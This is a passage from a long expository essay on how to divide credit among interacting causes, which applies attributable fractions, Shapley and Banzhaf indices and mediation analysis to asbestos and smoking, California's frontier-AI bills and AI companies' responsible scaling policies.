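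The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman devised diagrams that explain how this is possible. In *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, Rothman and Greenland (2005) draw each minimal sufficient set for a disease, in Mackie's sense, as a pie whose slices are the conditions in the set. A person falls ill when one pie is complete. One pie for lung cancer has a slice for smoking, another has a slice for asbestos, a third has both and a fourth has neither. Each pie also has slices for conditions that nobody has identified, such as a genetic susceptibility.

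A cancer that comes from a pie with both slices would not have happened if either smoking or asbestos had been absent, so it counts in full towards both fractions. This applies to at least 301 of the 451 cancers. The slices do not have to act at the same time. *On causal and preventive interdependence* (Pearce and Greenland, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of someone who smokes from age 18 to 20, works with asbestos from 45 to 65 and then develops a cancer that needed both exposures.

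With more slices the total can be higher still, as it was for the six conditions behind OpenAI's founding. People who overlook this can make a mistake that Rothman and Greenland found in a 1970s dispute. Scientists at the US National Institutes of Health had proposed that as much as 40 per cent of cancer was attributable to people's work. Critics added up the percentages due to smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and objected that much less than 40 per cent was left. The estimate may have been too high, but this argument does not show that it was, because a single cancer can be attributable to both smoking and work. Someone would make the same mistake by concluding that an idea was at most 20 per cent responsible for a safety policy because an institution was 80 per cent responsible.

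An attributable fraction can also be lower than the fraction of cancers that an exposure helped to cause. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes Sander Greenland and James Robins's distinction between "excess" cases, which would not have occurred without the exposure, and "etiologic" cases, in which the exposure played a part. If smoking caused a man's cancer but asbestos would otherwise have done so, his case is etiologic for smoking but not excess, just as the trainee assassin's shot caused a death that would have happened anyway.

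### Which exposure do we count first?

We can make the shares add up by introducing the exposures one at a time. After we subtract the 12 cancers per 10,000 men that would have occurred with neither exposure, 439 excess cancers remain.

| Order of counting | Smoking's part of the excess | Asbestos's part of the excess |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking, then asbestos | 83 (19%) | 356 (81%) |
| Asbestos, then smoking | 384 (87%) | 55 (13%) |

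The exposure we count second receives the whole interaction. We choose the order only for the calculation, so knowing that a man smoked before he worked with asbestos would not tell us which row to use.

### Cancers the data cannot tell apart

Luo and colleagues consider a worker who has been exposed to both smoking and asbestos and has developed lung cancer, and ask how much responsibility to assign to each exposure. They suppose that each person has a causal type, which determines whether he would develop cancer under each of the four combinations of smoking and asbestos exposure, so there are 16 possible types.

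Their two main assumptions are that the four groups in the table do not differ in other ways that affect the risk, and that neither exposure ever prevents cancer. The second assumption leaves six types. It is consistent with the data, since each exposure raises the average risk, but an exposure could still protect a few people. The worker cannot belong to the type that never develops cancer, so five remain. The table gives each type's share of the cancers among people with both exposures, then two rules for dividing responsibility between smoking and asbestos.

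| Type | Develops cancer | Share of the cancers | Equal-sharing rule (smoking/asbestos) | Workplace rule (smoking/asbestos) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synergistic | Only with both exposures | 67–79% | 50/50 | 40/60 |
| Smoking-only | Whenever he smokes | 6–18% | 100/0 | 80/20 |
| Asbestos-only | Whenever he has contact with asbestos | 0–12% | 0/100 | 0/100 |
| Parallel | With either exposure or both | 0–12% | 50/50 | 30/70 |
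| Doomed | Whatever his exposures | 2.7% | 0/0 | 0/10 |

Most of the shares in the third column are ranges. Pearce and Greenland explain why with two hypothetical pairs of people. In the first pair, one person would develop the disease from either exposure and the other only from both. Smoking alone produces one case, asbestos alone produces one, and both together produce two. In the second pair, one person is susceptible only to smoking and the other only to asbestos. The numbers of cases are the same as in the first pair, even though nobody in the second pair needed both exposures to develop the disease.

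If q is the number of parallel men among 10,000, the four risks imply these numbers for the other types:

- Synergistic: 301 + q
- Smoking-only: 83 − q
- Asbestos-only: 55 − q
- Doomed: 12

None of these numbers can be negative, so q is between 0 and 55. The number of synergistic men is therefore between 301 and 356, which is 67 to 79 per cent of the 451 cancers. Surveying a million more men would make the estimates of the four risks more precise, but it would not determine q.

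Under the equal-sharing rule, which Luo and colleagues call "active-only", this uncertainty disappears. Smoking bears responsibility for all of the smoking-only cancers and half of the synergistic and parallel ones:

(83 − q) + ½(301 + q) + ½q = 233.5

The q cancels out, so smoking's share is 233.5 out of 451, or 51.8 per cent. The same calculation gives asbestos 205.5 cancers, or 45.6 per cent. The remaining 2.7 per cent goes to background, meaning everything else that raised the worker's risk.

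The two exposure shares are also Shapley values, since both methods split the interaction equally. For smoking, the average of 83 and 384 is 233.5, and for asbestos, the average of 55 and 356 is 205.5.

The background's small share also depends on the rule. Of the 10,000 men with both exposures, 9,549 did not develop lung cancer, so those who did must have differed in some way, if only in luck. In Rothman's diagrams, the unidentified slices were as necessary to their cancers as smoking or asbestos. Luo and colleagues also try a rule that assigns the background some of the responsibility for every type, which raises its share to 37 per cent and lowers those of smoking and asbestos to 33 and 30.

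### A rule that puts asbestos first

The workplace rule is for cases where a court considers negligent exposure to asbestos more blameworthy than smoking. It gives asbestos 56 to 57 per cent of the responsibility and smoking 40 to 41 per cent, which reverses their order. The results are ranges because q no longer cancels out, but each range is only 1.2 percentage points wide. Switching from equal sharing to the workplace rule changes asbestos's share by more than 10 points, so the choice of rule matters far more here than the missing data.

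The workplace rule assigns asbestos a fifth of the responsibility for cancers that smoking alone would have caused, on the grounds that the employer created a dangerous environment. A critic could therefore object that the rule is not about causes at all. But asbestos can get a larger share than smoking even without this feature. If we give each exposure its separate effect and give asbestos 60 per cent of the interaction, asbestos gets 52 per cent of the total and smoking gets 45 per cent. Asbestos gets the larger share whenever its part of the interaction exceeds about 55 per cent.

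Courts also have to choose how to assign responsibility. Under one common test, an exposure is responsible if it at least doubled the risk, because it was then more likely than not to have been necessary for the disease. Both exposures pass this test in Telemark, where smoking multiplies the risk by 6.7 for men who have worked with asbestos, and asbestos multiplies it by 4.7 for smokers. In *Sienkiewicz v. Greif* (2011), a case about another cancer caused by asbestos, exposure at work had multiplied the risk by only about 1.18. According to Luo and colleagues, the UK Supreme Court still assigned full responsibility to the workplace, because it had "materially increased the risk".

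Better data can sometimes settle which cause has the largest share. Luo and colleagues repeat their calculations with an invented risk of 4 per cent for asbestos alone, leaving the other three risks unchanged. Asbestos then has the largest share under all four rules they try, including one designed to be hard on smokers. Asbestos alone now accounts for almost all of the excess, so little remains that the rules could divide differently. A sufficiently extreme rule could still give smoking the largest share, but only by blaming it for cancers that asbestos would have caused without smoking.

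### How far can the shares move?

In the economics paper *Causal Attribution Bounds*, Weitze (2025) proposes a limit on the rules for dividing the combined effect of two causes. Weitze calls a rule "causal" if it gives each cause all of its separate effect and any fraction of the effects they produce jointly, and proves that these are exactly the rules that meet four conditions. Two of the conditions, linearity and no credit for a cause with no effect, are close to Shapley's axioms. The third is that a cause never gets blame if it always helps. The fourth requires consistency between cases where the first cause brings about the second and cases where the first prevents the second.

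The workplace rule fails the condition about causes with no effect. So does the common advertising practice of crediting a sale to the last advertisement the customer saw, even if that advertisement made no difference. Many rules remain, and in Telemark they allow smoking's share of the excess to be anywhere from 19 to 87 per cent and asbestos's anywhere from 13 to 81. The ends of these ranges come from counting each exposure first or second.

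Weitze suggests reporting the whole range, 19 to 87 per cent, which he calls attribution bounds. If doctors could tell from a tumour whether it had needed both exposures, they could narrow the range of 67 to 79 per cent for the synergistic type, but not the attribution bounds, which reflect an ambiguity in the question. Weitze finds the same ambiguity even when the outcome of every combination is known for each individual.

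The Shapley value does not remove the ambiguity either, because it has several versions when one cause affects the other. Suppose an advertisement has no direct effect on sales but leads a customer to see a second one, which produces a sale worth $10. In one version, the second advertisement stays in place when the first is removed, so the second gets all $10 of the credit. In another, removing the first also removes the second, and each gets $5. Luo and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that smoking and asbestos do not affect each other.

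The bounds can be wide or narrow. Weitze reanalysed an experiment in which researchers gave 265 Americans a news story about either Latino or European immigrants, then measured their anxiety and their hostility to immigration. The rise in hostility credited to the story ranged from 0.04 to 0.16 standard deviations, depending on the rule. Only the higher figure was statistically distinguishable from zero, so a researcher could have got either result by choosing the rule.

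In a second experiment, Jamaican toddlers received extra food, extra play and stimulation, or both. The two treatments barely interacted, and the credit for stimulation in raising later earnings ranged only from 0.172 to 0.178 on a logarithmic scale, depending on the attribution rule. But the estimated combined effect on earnings was not statistically significant. Narrow attribution bounds show that the choice of rule hardly matters, but the effect being divided may still be uncertain.

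Weitze advises people facing a specific decision to work out the best choice directly, without assigning credit first. The critics of using Shapley values to choose what to fund give the same advice.

### What a single history lacks

Each cell of the Telemark table represents a group of men, but the history of a particular lab or law provides only a single case, in one cell of its table. Historians therefore lack not only the causal types but also the risks from which Luo and colleagues begin.

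They also lack a clear idea of what "absent" means. Researchers can observe non-smokers, but a founder absent from one project will be doing something else. An example in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Two self-driving cars crash at a snowy junction because neither brakes. If they had braked, the first would have failed to stop 20 per cent of the time and the second 60 per cent. To find what each car contributed, Mu and Najib assume that the other car does its best to avoid the crash. The first car's Shapley value is then 0.64 and the second's is 0.24. If we assume instead that an absent car was never on the road, a crash requires both cars, and each gets 0.5.

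Comparable cases could fill some of the gaps. Governments that heard the warnings of 2023 but did not call a summit give us some idea of what the warnings achieved without a willing host. We would also need a government that wanted to host a summit but had heard no warnings. AI companies vary more, because some have adopted a safety practice with an internal team pushing for it and some without one.

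Such comparisons are much weaker than those in Telemark. A company with a strong safety team probably differs from its competitors in other ways that affect what it adopts. Unlike cases of lung cancer, these cases also influence one another. Once Britain announced a summit, other governments had less reason to hold their own. The assumption that no cause prevents the outcome is doubtful too, since arguments about the danger of AI led some people to call for a pause and helped persuade others to found a lab.

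Even rough comparisons could show whether the interaction is large. If companies that know about a safety test usually run it whether or not anyone campaigns for it, and campaigns achieve little without the idea, the idea gets most of the credit under any rule that meets Weitze's conditions. If hardly any company runs the test without both the idea and a campaign, more cases would only confirm that the division of credit depends on the rule.

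## California's frontier AI bills: shares fixed by voting rules

A constitution specifies which combinations of votes turn a bill into law, including combinations that have never occurred. When we divide credit for a law among the people who voted on it, we can therefore take the value function from the rules instead of guessing it. California has twice tried to regulate frontier models, the largest and most capable AI systems. The same senator wrote both bills, and the same governor vetoed the first and signed the second.

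### The bill Newsom vetoed

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and needed at least 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the earlier bill would have required developers to take safety precautions before training, be able to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. If a model caused serious harm, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train it.

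In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that promote it. The sponsors of SB 1047 were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Elon Musk supported the bill, while Meta, OpenAI and several Democratic members of Congress opposed it. In August Wiener weakened the bill, partly by dropping a penalty for perjury. Dario Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but did not formally endorse it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). The California Chamber of Commerce told legislators in *Vote “No” on SB 1047* (2024) that no amount of fine-tuning could fix the bill.

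The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

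### The bill he signed

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on regulating frontier models. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, led the group. In their final report in June 2025, they recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices and report dangerous incidents.

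Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January. Its final version required developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. It also required all frontier developers to report serious safety incidents, and it legally protected employees who raised concerns. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored this bill too, with the Secure AI Project. Anthropic supported it, and two technology trade groups opposed it. The Chamber of Commerce now said it would drop its opposition if the legislature made further changes. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

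The table gives the votes on both bills. The Senate voted twice on each, because the Assembly had amended them.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Votes needed to pass | Votes needed to override a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, first vote | 32–1 | 37–0 | 21 | – |
| Assembly | 48–16 | 59–7 | 41 | 54 |
| Senate, final vote | 30–9 | 29–8 | 21 | 27 |
| Governor | Vetoed | Signed | | |

The figures for SB 53 come from LegiScan's *CA SB53*. Those for SB 1047 come from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), which gives the first Senate vote, and from an encyclopedia entry, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The California Budget Center lists the votes needed. Both thresholds are fractions of each house's full membership, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote.

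### The pivotal voter

*A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (Shapley and Shubik, 1954) applied the Shapley value to voting. Its value function is 1 for any group that can pass a bill on its own and 0 for any other group. If voters join the bill's supporters one at a time in random order, the pivotal voter is the one who gives them enough votes to pass it. A voter's Shapley–Shubik index is the fraction of all possible orders in which that voter is pivotal.

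Suppose a legislature has three members, and a bill needs the support of two of them and the governor. The governor is equally likely to join first, second, third or fourth. The table shows who is pivotal in each case, with and without a rule that lets all three legislators together override a veto.

| When the governor joins | Pivotal voter without an override rule | Pivotal voter with an override rule |
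|---|---|---|
| First | Second legislator to join | Second legislator to join |
| Second | Second legislator to join | Second legislator to join |
| Third | Governor | Governor |
| Fourth | Governor | Third legislator to join |

Without an override rule, the governor is pivotal half the time, and the three legislators split the other half equally, so each has an index of 1/6. With the rule, the governor is pivotal only when joining third, and all four people have an index of 1/4. They are equal because passing a bill now takes any three of the four, so the governor's signature counts the same as a legislator's vote.

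Shapley and Shubik calculated the index for the US federal government, where Congress can also override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. They found that the President, a senator and a representative had power in the ratio 350 to 9 to 2. The President had about a sixth of the total power, and the Senate and the House of Representatives had about five twelfths each.

The President is pivotal only if he joins after half of each house has joined but before two-thirds has. The difference between those fractions is one sixth, which roughly explains his share. Before that range the bill still needs more votes in Congress, and after it Congress can pass the bill without him.

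California requires the same majorities but has smaller houses. The method gives the governor about 15 per cent of the power, each senator 1.1 per cent and each Assembly member 0.5 per cent. These figures are the same for SB 1047, SB 53 and any other bill subject to the same voting rules.

### A different index from the same rules

The lawyer John Banzhaf proposed another index in 1965, reviving an idea that Lionel Penrose had published in 1946. To calculate it, we list every way the other people could vote, ignoring orders of arrival, and count how often one person's vote would change the result.

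In the small example without an override rule, the three legislators can vote in eight ways. The governor's decision matters in the four where at least two of them vote yes, or half the time. Each legislator's vote matters in two of the eight combinations of the other people's votes, or a quarter of the time, when the governor and exactly one of the other two legislators say yes. The four people's fractions sum to 5/4. Dividing each by 5/4 gives the governor 40 per cent and each legislator 20 per cent, compared with 50 and 17 per cent on the Shapley–Shubik index. With the override rule, everyone gets 25 per cent on both indices.

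The gap is larger for the real legislature.

| | Shapley–Shubik index | Banzhaf index, scaled to sum to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Governor | 15% | 7% |
| Each senator | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Each Assembly member | 0.5% | 0.7% |

The indices differ because they weight the possible combinations of votes differently. Banzhaf's treats all combinations as equally likely, as if every legislator tossed a coin. Large majorities are then extremely rare, and the chance that both houses reach two-thirds is less than 1 in 40,000. The Shapley–Shubik index is equivalent to assuming that every legislator has the same probability of voting yes and that this probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so some bills are popular with almost everyone and others with almost no one.

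Newsom vetoed 189 bills in 2024, and CalMatters (2024) reported that 170 of them had passed with more than two-thirds of both houses. This is evidence against Banzhaf's assumption, that legislators vote like independent coin tosses, as a description of bills that reach the governor. It does not establish the Shapley–Shubik assumption either, because legislators rarely vote on bills that almost all of them oppose. Calculating the governor's share of power requires choosing one of these assumptions or some other, and the constitution does not determine which. The split is therefore partly conventional, even though the value function is known exactly.

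### What happened on the day

Both indices measure power before anyone knows how people will vote. Once the votes are in, we can look at whose decision made a difference, and for SB 1047 that had little to do with either index.

The bill passed with seven more votes than it needed in the Assembly and nine more in the Senate, so no single legislator was pivotal. Newsom was pivotal because the bill would have become law if he had signed it, and the Assembly's 48 votes were six short of the number needed to override his veto. His counterfactual contribution to the bill's failure was therefore 100%, and each legislator's was zero.

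Probably no single Assembly member was pivotal, even though the Los Angeles Times reported the vote on SB 1047 as 41–9 and a bill needs 41 votes to pass. Members can add their votes after the presiding officer announces a result, so the 41 votes were probably an early count. On the same day, the presiding officer announced that another bill had passed by 41 to 0, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Floor* (2024), but the California Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) lists 77 votes in favour. SB 1047 had seven more supporters available, and one of them could have replaced any of the 41 who dropped out.

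SB 53, by contrast, received 59 votes in the Assembly and 29 in the Senate, enough in both houses to override a veto. If Newsom had vetoed the bill and every legislator had then voted the same way, it would still have become law. By this test, neither the governor nor any single legislator was pivotal.

Newsom's contribution also depends on what we compare his signature with. According to Justia's *California Constitution*, a bill becomes law if the governor neither signs it nor returns it by a deadline. The deadline for SB 53 fell in mid-October, so signing it rather than doing nothing only made it law about two weeks earlier. The power indices count an absent governor as a refusal, but in California, if the governor did nothing, every bill the legislature passed would become law.

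### Rules that nobody uses

Legislators probably would not have overridden a veto of SB 53, although the argument that the bill did not need Newsom assumes they would have. The legislature last overrode a veto of a bill in 1979. Wiener told CalMatters that overrides "just don't happen", although he thought legislators should sometimes attempt them. Dan Schnur, who teaches politics at Berkeley, said that a governor who is overridden tends to veto more bills, especially those of the members who voted against him.

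Micheli (2025) explains in *Considering vetoed bills in California* that to override a veto in an even-numbered year, legislators must also call themselves back from recess and act before 30 November. They did not do so for SB 1047, and even if they had, an override would have needed six extra votes in the Assembly.

If legislators never override a veto, the governor can in practice block any bill, so the value function without an override rule describes how legislators behave. With that function, the governor's Shapley–Shubik index in California rises from 15 to about 45 per cent, for the same reason that it rose from 1/4 to 1/2 in the small example.

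Party loyalty could also have the opposite effect. In 2024 Democrats held 62 seats in the Assembly and 31 in the Senate, more than two-thirds of each. If they always voted together, they could pass any bill whatever the governor did, and his index would be zero. Which of the three figures we use depends on how we expect people to behave, which can't be determined from the constitution.

The rules for the final votes also leave out the committees, which can usually stop a bill by declining to approve it. In both houses the appropriations committee put SB 53 on its "suspense file", where it holds bills with significant costs before choosing which may proceed. A member of such a committee has more power over those bills than a colleague who votes only at the end, but the calculation above gives both the same share. We could include committees by writing a longer value function, which would be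 tedious but would still require less guesswork than the table of causes for the founding of OpenAI.

### People without a vote

Wiener was one of 40 senators, so his share of the power over each of his own bills is 1.1 per cent under the Shapley–Shubik index. The sponsors, the companies and the expert group have a share of zero because none of them could vote. These shares are correct as measures of voting power, but they measure influence poorly, because SB 53 would not have existed in anything like the same form if Wiener had lost interest in AI after the veto.

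Adding these people to the value function brings back the guesswork that the voting rules removed. For example, we would have to estimate how many votes SB 53 would have won without the experts' report, or whether Newsom would have signed it without Anthropic's support.

The Senate first passed SB 53 by 37 to 0 on 28 May 2025, before the experts published their final report, so the report cannot have caused the unanimous vote. Their draft had been public since March and might have helped. But the version the Senate approved in May mainly contained protections for employees who reported dangers and plans for a public computing centre. Wiener added the rules on publishing safety frameworks in July, three weeks after the final report. The report is therefore much more likely to have influenced the law's contents than the legislature's initial willingness to pass it.

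The opponents also influenced the law's contents. According to the committee's analysis, Wiener responded to their objections by removing a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. A trade group that lost the final vote could still have had more effect on the law than most of the legislators who voted for it. These concessions count against the group if the outcome being measured is how strict the law is. If the outcome is only whether California passed an AI safety bill, the group's influence on the contents is left out, or even counts as help, since the concessions may have won votes.

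Newsom's veto message is some evidence of which arguments influenced him. Like Meta, he mentioned the danger of holding back innovation. Although OpenAI had argued that the federal government should take the lead, Newsom rejected the view that California had no role in regulating risks to national security. This suggests that OpenAI's argument did not persuade him. But governors choose which reasons to publish, and the company's opposition could have influenced him even if he did not accept its case.

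Newsom's part in SB 53 is harder to describe because he also helped create the need for it by vetoing SB 1047. *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, from the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter, calls the law a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. Newsom gave California a law it would have lacked if he had vetoed both bills. But if he had signed SB 1047, the state would have had a more demanding law a year earlier. An index calculated separately for each bill cannot reflect this, because the calculation for SB 53 leaves out what happened to SB 1047.

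Wiener and the experts could also draw on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published. SB 53 made frameworks of this kind compulsory, so part of the credit for the law's contents belongs to whoever persuaded the companies to write theirs.

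## Responsible scaling policies: channels that act through one another

The frameworks that SB 53 made compulsory began as a proposal for "responsible scaling policies". A company with such a policy tests its new models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. If a model has such a capability, the company must have stronger safeguards in place before going further. People persuaded by the proposal urged companies to adopt it, and one company later hired one of them to rewrite its policy. Ideas, people and institutions therefore influenced one another as well as the outcome, which makes their contributions even harder to separate.

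### From a proposal to a law

Paul Christiano developed the proposal with ARC Evals, a team at his Alignment Research Center that tested models for dangerous capabilities. The team became an independent nonprofit, METR, in December 2023. According to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a good policy states which capabilities would make it unsafe to continue, how the company will test for them and what protections the company needs. It also states what the company will do, including pausing, if its protections fall behind, and how outsiders can check that the company follows the policy. METR credited Christiano with much of the content and thanked Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language.

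METR published this on 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic published its own policy. But Anthropic (2023) described its commitments as "in the spirit of" the framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and added in its announcement that this framework had "inspired our approach". The dates alone could therefore mislead a historian into concluding that METR had generalised from Anthropic's example.

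The same few people were involved with several of the organisations. Karnofsky, who then worked at Open Phil and is married to Anthropic's president, helped METR develop and pitch the idea. Christiano was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company's board had to consult before changing the policy. He also promoted the idea, but wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation.

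OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Days later, at a summit in Seoul that followed the one at Bletchley Park, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies besides Anthropic that have adopted a framework. California, New York and the European Union have since started to require large developers to write one.

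In the table below, a link is documented if someone involved recorded the influence, and inferred if the evidence is mainly that one thing came after another and resembled it.

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal by Christiano and ARC Evals led to Anthropic's policy | Anthropic acknowledged this at the time | Documented |
| Karnofsky's advocacy led companies to adopt policies | He pitched the idea, but we do not know whose decisions he changed | Inferred |
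| Anthropic's policy led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write theirs | Anthropic says so, and the dates fit | Inferred |
| The companies' policies led to the Seoul commitments | The commitments came later and resemble the policies | Inferred |
| The Seoul commitments led more companies to write frameworks | The companies promised to, but some might have done it anyway | Promise documented, effect inferred |
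| The frameworks influenced SB 53 and the other laws | Anthropic and outside analysts say so, and the contents are similar | Inferred |
| Problems with the policy led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause | Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, gives this reason | Documented |

Most of the documented links are within Anthropic, whose staff knew which proposals they had read and whom they had consulted. Similarities between different organisations' policies could also come from a shared source. METR noted in September 2023 that a California state senator and Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, were already discussing responsible scaling, so legislators could have picked up the idea without any company's example.

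Governments influenced companies too. Anthropic's first policy cited British, European and American policy proposals, and Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* welcomed the British government's support for such policies. Google DeepMind published its framework eight months after Anthropic's and just before the Seoul summit, so the approaching summit may have influenced it more than Anthropic's example did.

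### The promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pausing training or delaying releases whenever it could not meet its own safety requirements. Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and moves the most demanding safeguards into the recommendations. Anthropic also promised to publish a list of safety goals, and to publish a report on the risks from its models every three to six months.

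Anthropic (2026) said it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one of its thresholds. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A single company might also be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for later models. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

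In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) adds that the old policy put pressure on the people assessing risk. Deciding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause, so staff had a strong incentive to decide that it had not. He does not think they made unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure himself.

He also writes that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of these policies. METR's statement partly supports him, because it allowed a company to continue in some circumstances if its rivals were creating unacceptable risks. But Anthropic had told the British government that the commitment to pause was perhaps the most notable part of its policy. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's exception originally covered only an "extreme emergency", and that the company broadened it in the second version. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz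 writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments.

Whether Christiano and METR still deserve credit therefore depends on which outcome is being credited. The practice of AI companies publishing safety frameworks has lasted and spread, while a leading company's promise to stop, even if others did not, lasted 29 months.

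### One policy, counted three times

Suppose an idea inspires a champion inside a company, the champion sets up a safety team, and the team writes a policy. Without the idea there would be no champion, without the champion there would be no team, and without the team there would be no policy. Removing any one of the three would therefore remove the policy, so each made a difference of one policy, and their contributions add up to three policies.

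The contributions to OpenAI's founding also added up to more than the outcome, but there the reason was that the new lab needed a donor, organisers and a leading scientist at the same time. In the chain, a team that already exists can write the policy even if the champion has left. So, as in the example of the two advertisements, the champion made a difference only if removing the champion also removes what followed.

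The history of responsible scaling policies combines the two structures. The idea motivated people to approach companies and gave them something to propose. An equally persuasive person with no proposal would probably have achieved much less.

### Splitting an idea's effect into four parts

When one cause affects an outcome by changing something in between, epidemiologists call this mediation, and the thing in between is the mediator. In this case the idea is the cause, the champion is the mediator and the company's adoption of a policy is the outcome. Suppose these are the probabilities that a company adopts a policy:

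| | No champion | Champion |
|---|---|---|
| Does not know the idea | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Knows the idea | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Suppose also that knowing the idea raises the chance that the company has a champion from 0.1 to 0.6. The probability of adoption with the idea is then

(0.4 × 0.2) + (0.6 × 0.8) = 0.56

and without it

(0.9 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.11

The idea's total effect is the difference, 0.45.

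Traditional mediation analysis would divide this into a direct effect and one that runs through the champion. Hilkens, Hammerton and colleagues (2024), in *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects*, warn that this can be misleading when the cause and the mediator interact. They recommend a method by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele that divides the effect into four parts, using the interaction between the idea and the champion, which is 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5.

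| Part | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect: what the idea does without a champion | 0.2 − 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Interaction alone: what the idea adds by working with a champion who would have been there anyway | 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Interaction with mediation: what it adds by producing a champion and then working with them | 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.1) | 0.25 |
| Mediation alone: what the champion it produces would achieve even without it | (0.2 − 0.1) × (0.6 − 0.1) | 0.05 |
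| Total | | 0.45 |

More than half of the idea's effect comes from recruiting a champion who then needs the idea to succeed. In *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) write that statisticians often treat this part, the mediated interaction, as a nuisance, but they think doctors can learn something important from it. For responsible scaling policies, it measures how much of the effect depended on the idea both winning advocates and working in combination with them.

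Mediation and interaction each account for 0.30 of the idea's effect, or 67 per cent. The two percentages add up to 133 because the 0.25 counts towards both. Both are percentages of the idea's effect, so they don't measure the share of credit the champion deserves. Once a company knows the idea, having a champion raises the probability of adoption by 0.6. If we credited the champion with 0.6 and the idea with 0.45, the total would be 1.05, although the probability of adoption is only 0.8 even with both.

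### Starting with a champion in place

The direct effect in this table is the idea's effect at a company without a champion. We could equally define it as the idea's effect at a company with one. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes the reference level of the mediator as "arbitrarily chosen", and changing that level changes two of the four parts.

| Part | Reference: no champion | Reference: champion present |
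|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Interaction alone | 0.05 | −0.45 |
| Interaction with mediation | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mediation alone | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total | 0.45 | 0.45 |

With a champion, the idea raises the probability of adoption from 0.2 to 0.8, so the direct effect is now 0.60. But only one company in ten would have a champion without the idea. If the idea produced no new champions, its average effect would be (0.9 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 0.6) = 0.15. The −0.45 is the correction from 0.60 to 0.15 and doesn't mean that the idea and the champion interfered with each other.

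The first two parts add up to 0.15 in both columns, so the amount that runs through the champion is 67 per cent of the total in each. But the percentage due to interaction falls from 67 to −44, so it is of very little use unless the reference is reported with it.

A funder may have a good reason to prefer one reference. Spreading the idea will add 0.60 if the funder is going to pay for a champion at every company, but 0.10 if no company will have a champion whatever happens.

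### What we would have to assume

These calculations treat the probabilities as known causal effects. To estimate them from real companies, we would need to make four assumptions:

- Nothing we have failed to measure affects both whether a company knows the idea and whether it adopts a policy.
- Nothing we have failed to measure affects both whether it has a champion and whether it adopts a policy.
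- Nothing we have failed to measure affects both whether it knows the idea and whether it has a champion.
- The idea does not change anything else that affects both the champion and adoption.

The first two are enough to estimate the direct effect and subtract it from the total, which gives the sum of the other three parts. Dividing that sum into its parts requires all four.

Even a good experiment does not guarantee them. Hilkens and colleagues illustrate the method with a trial that randomly assigned 130 people with Parkinson's disease to aerobic exercise or a non-aerobic programme. After six months, the aerobic group had milder movement problems. The researchers wanted to know how much of this was due to improved fitness. But how much fitter each person became was not random, and someone whose disease was progressing slowly might have found it easier to get fit. Hilkens and colleagues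 assumed that no such factor had affected both fitness and movement, and acknowledged that this might be wrong.

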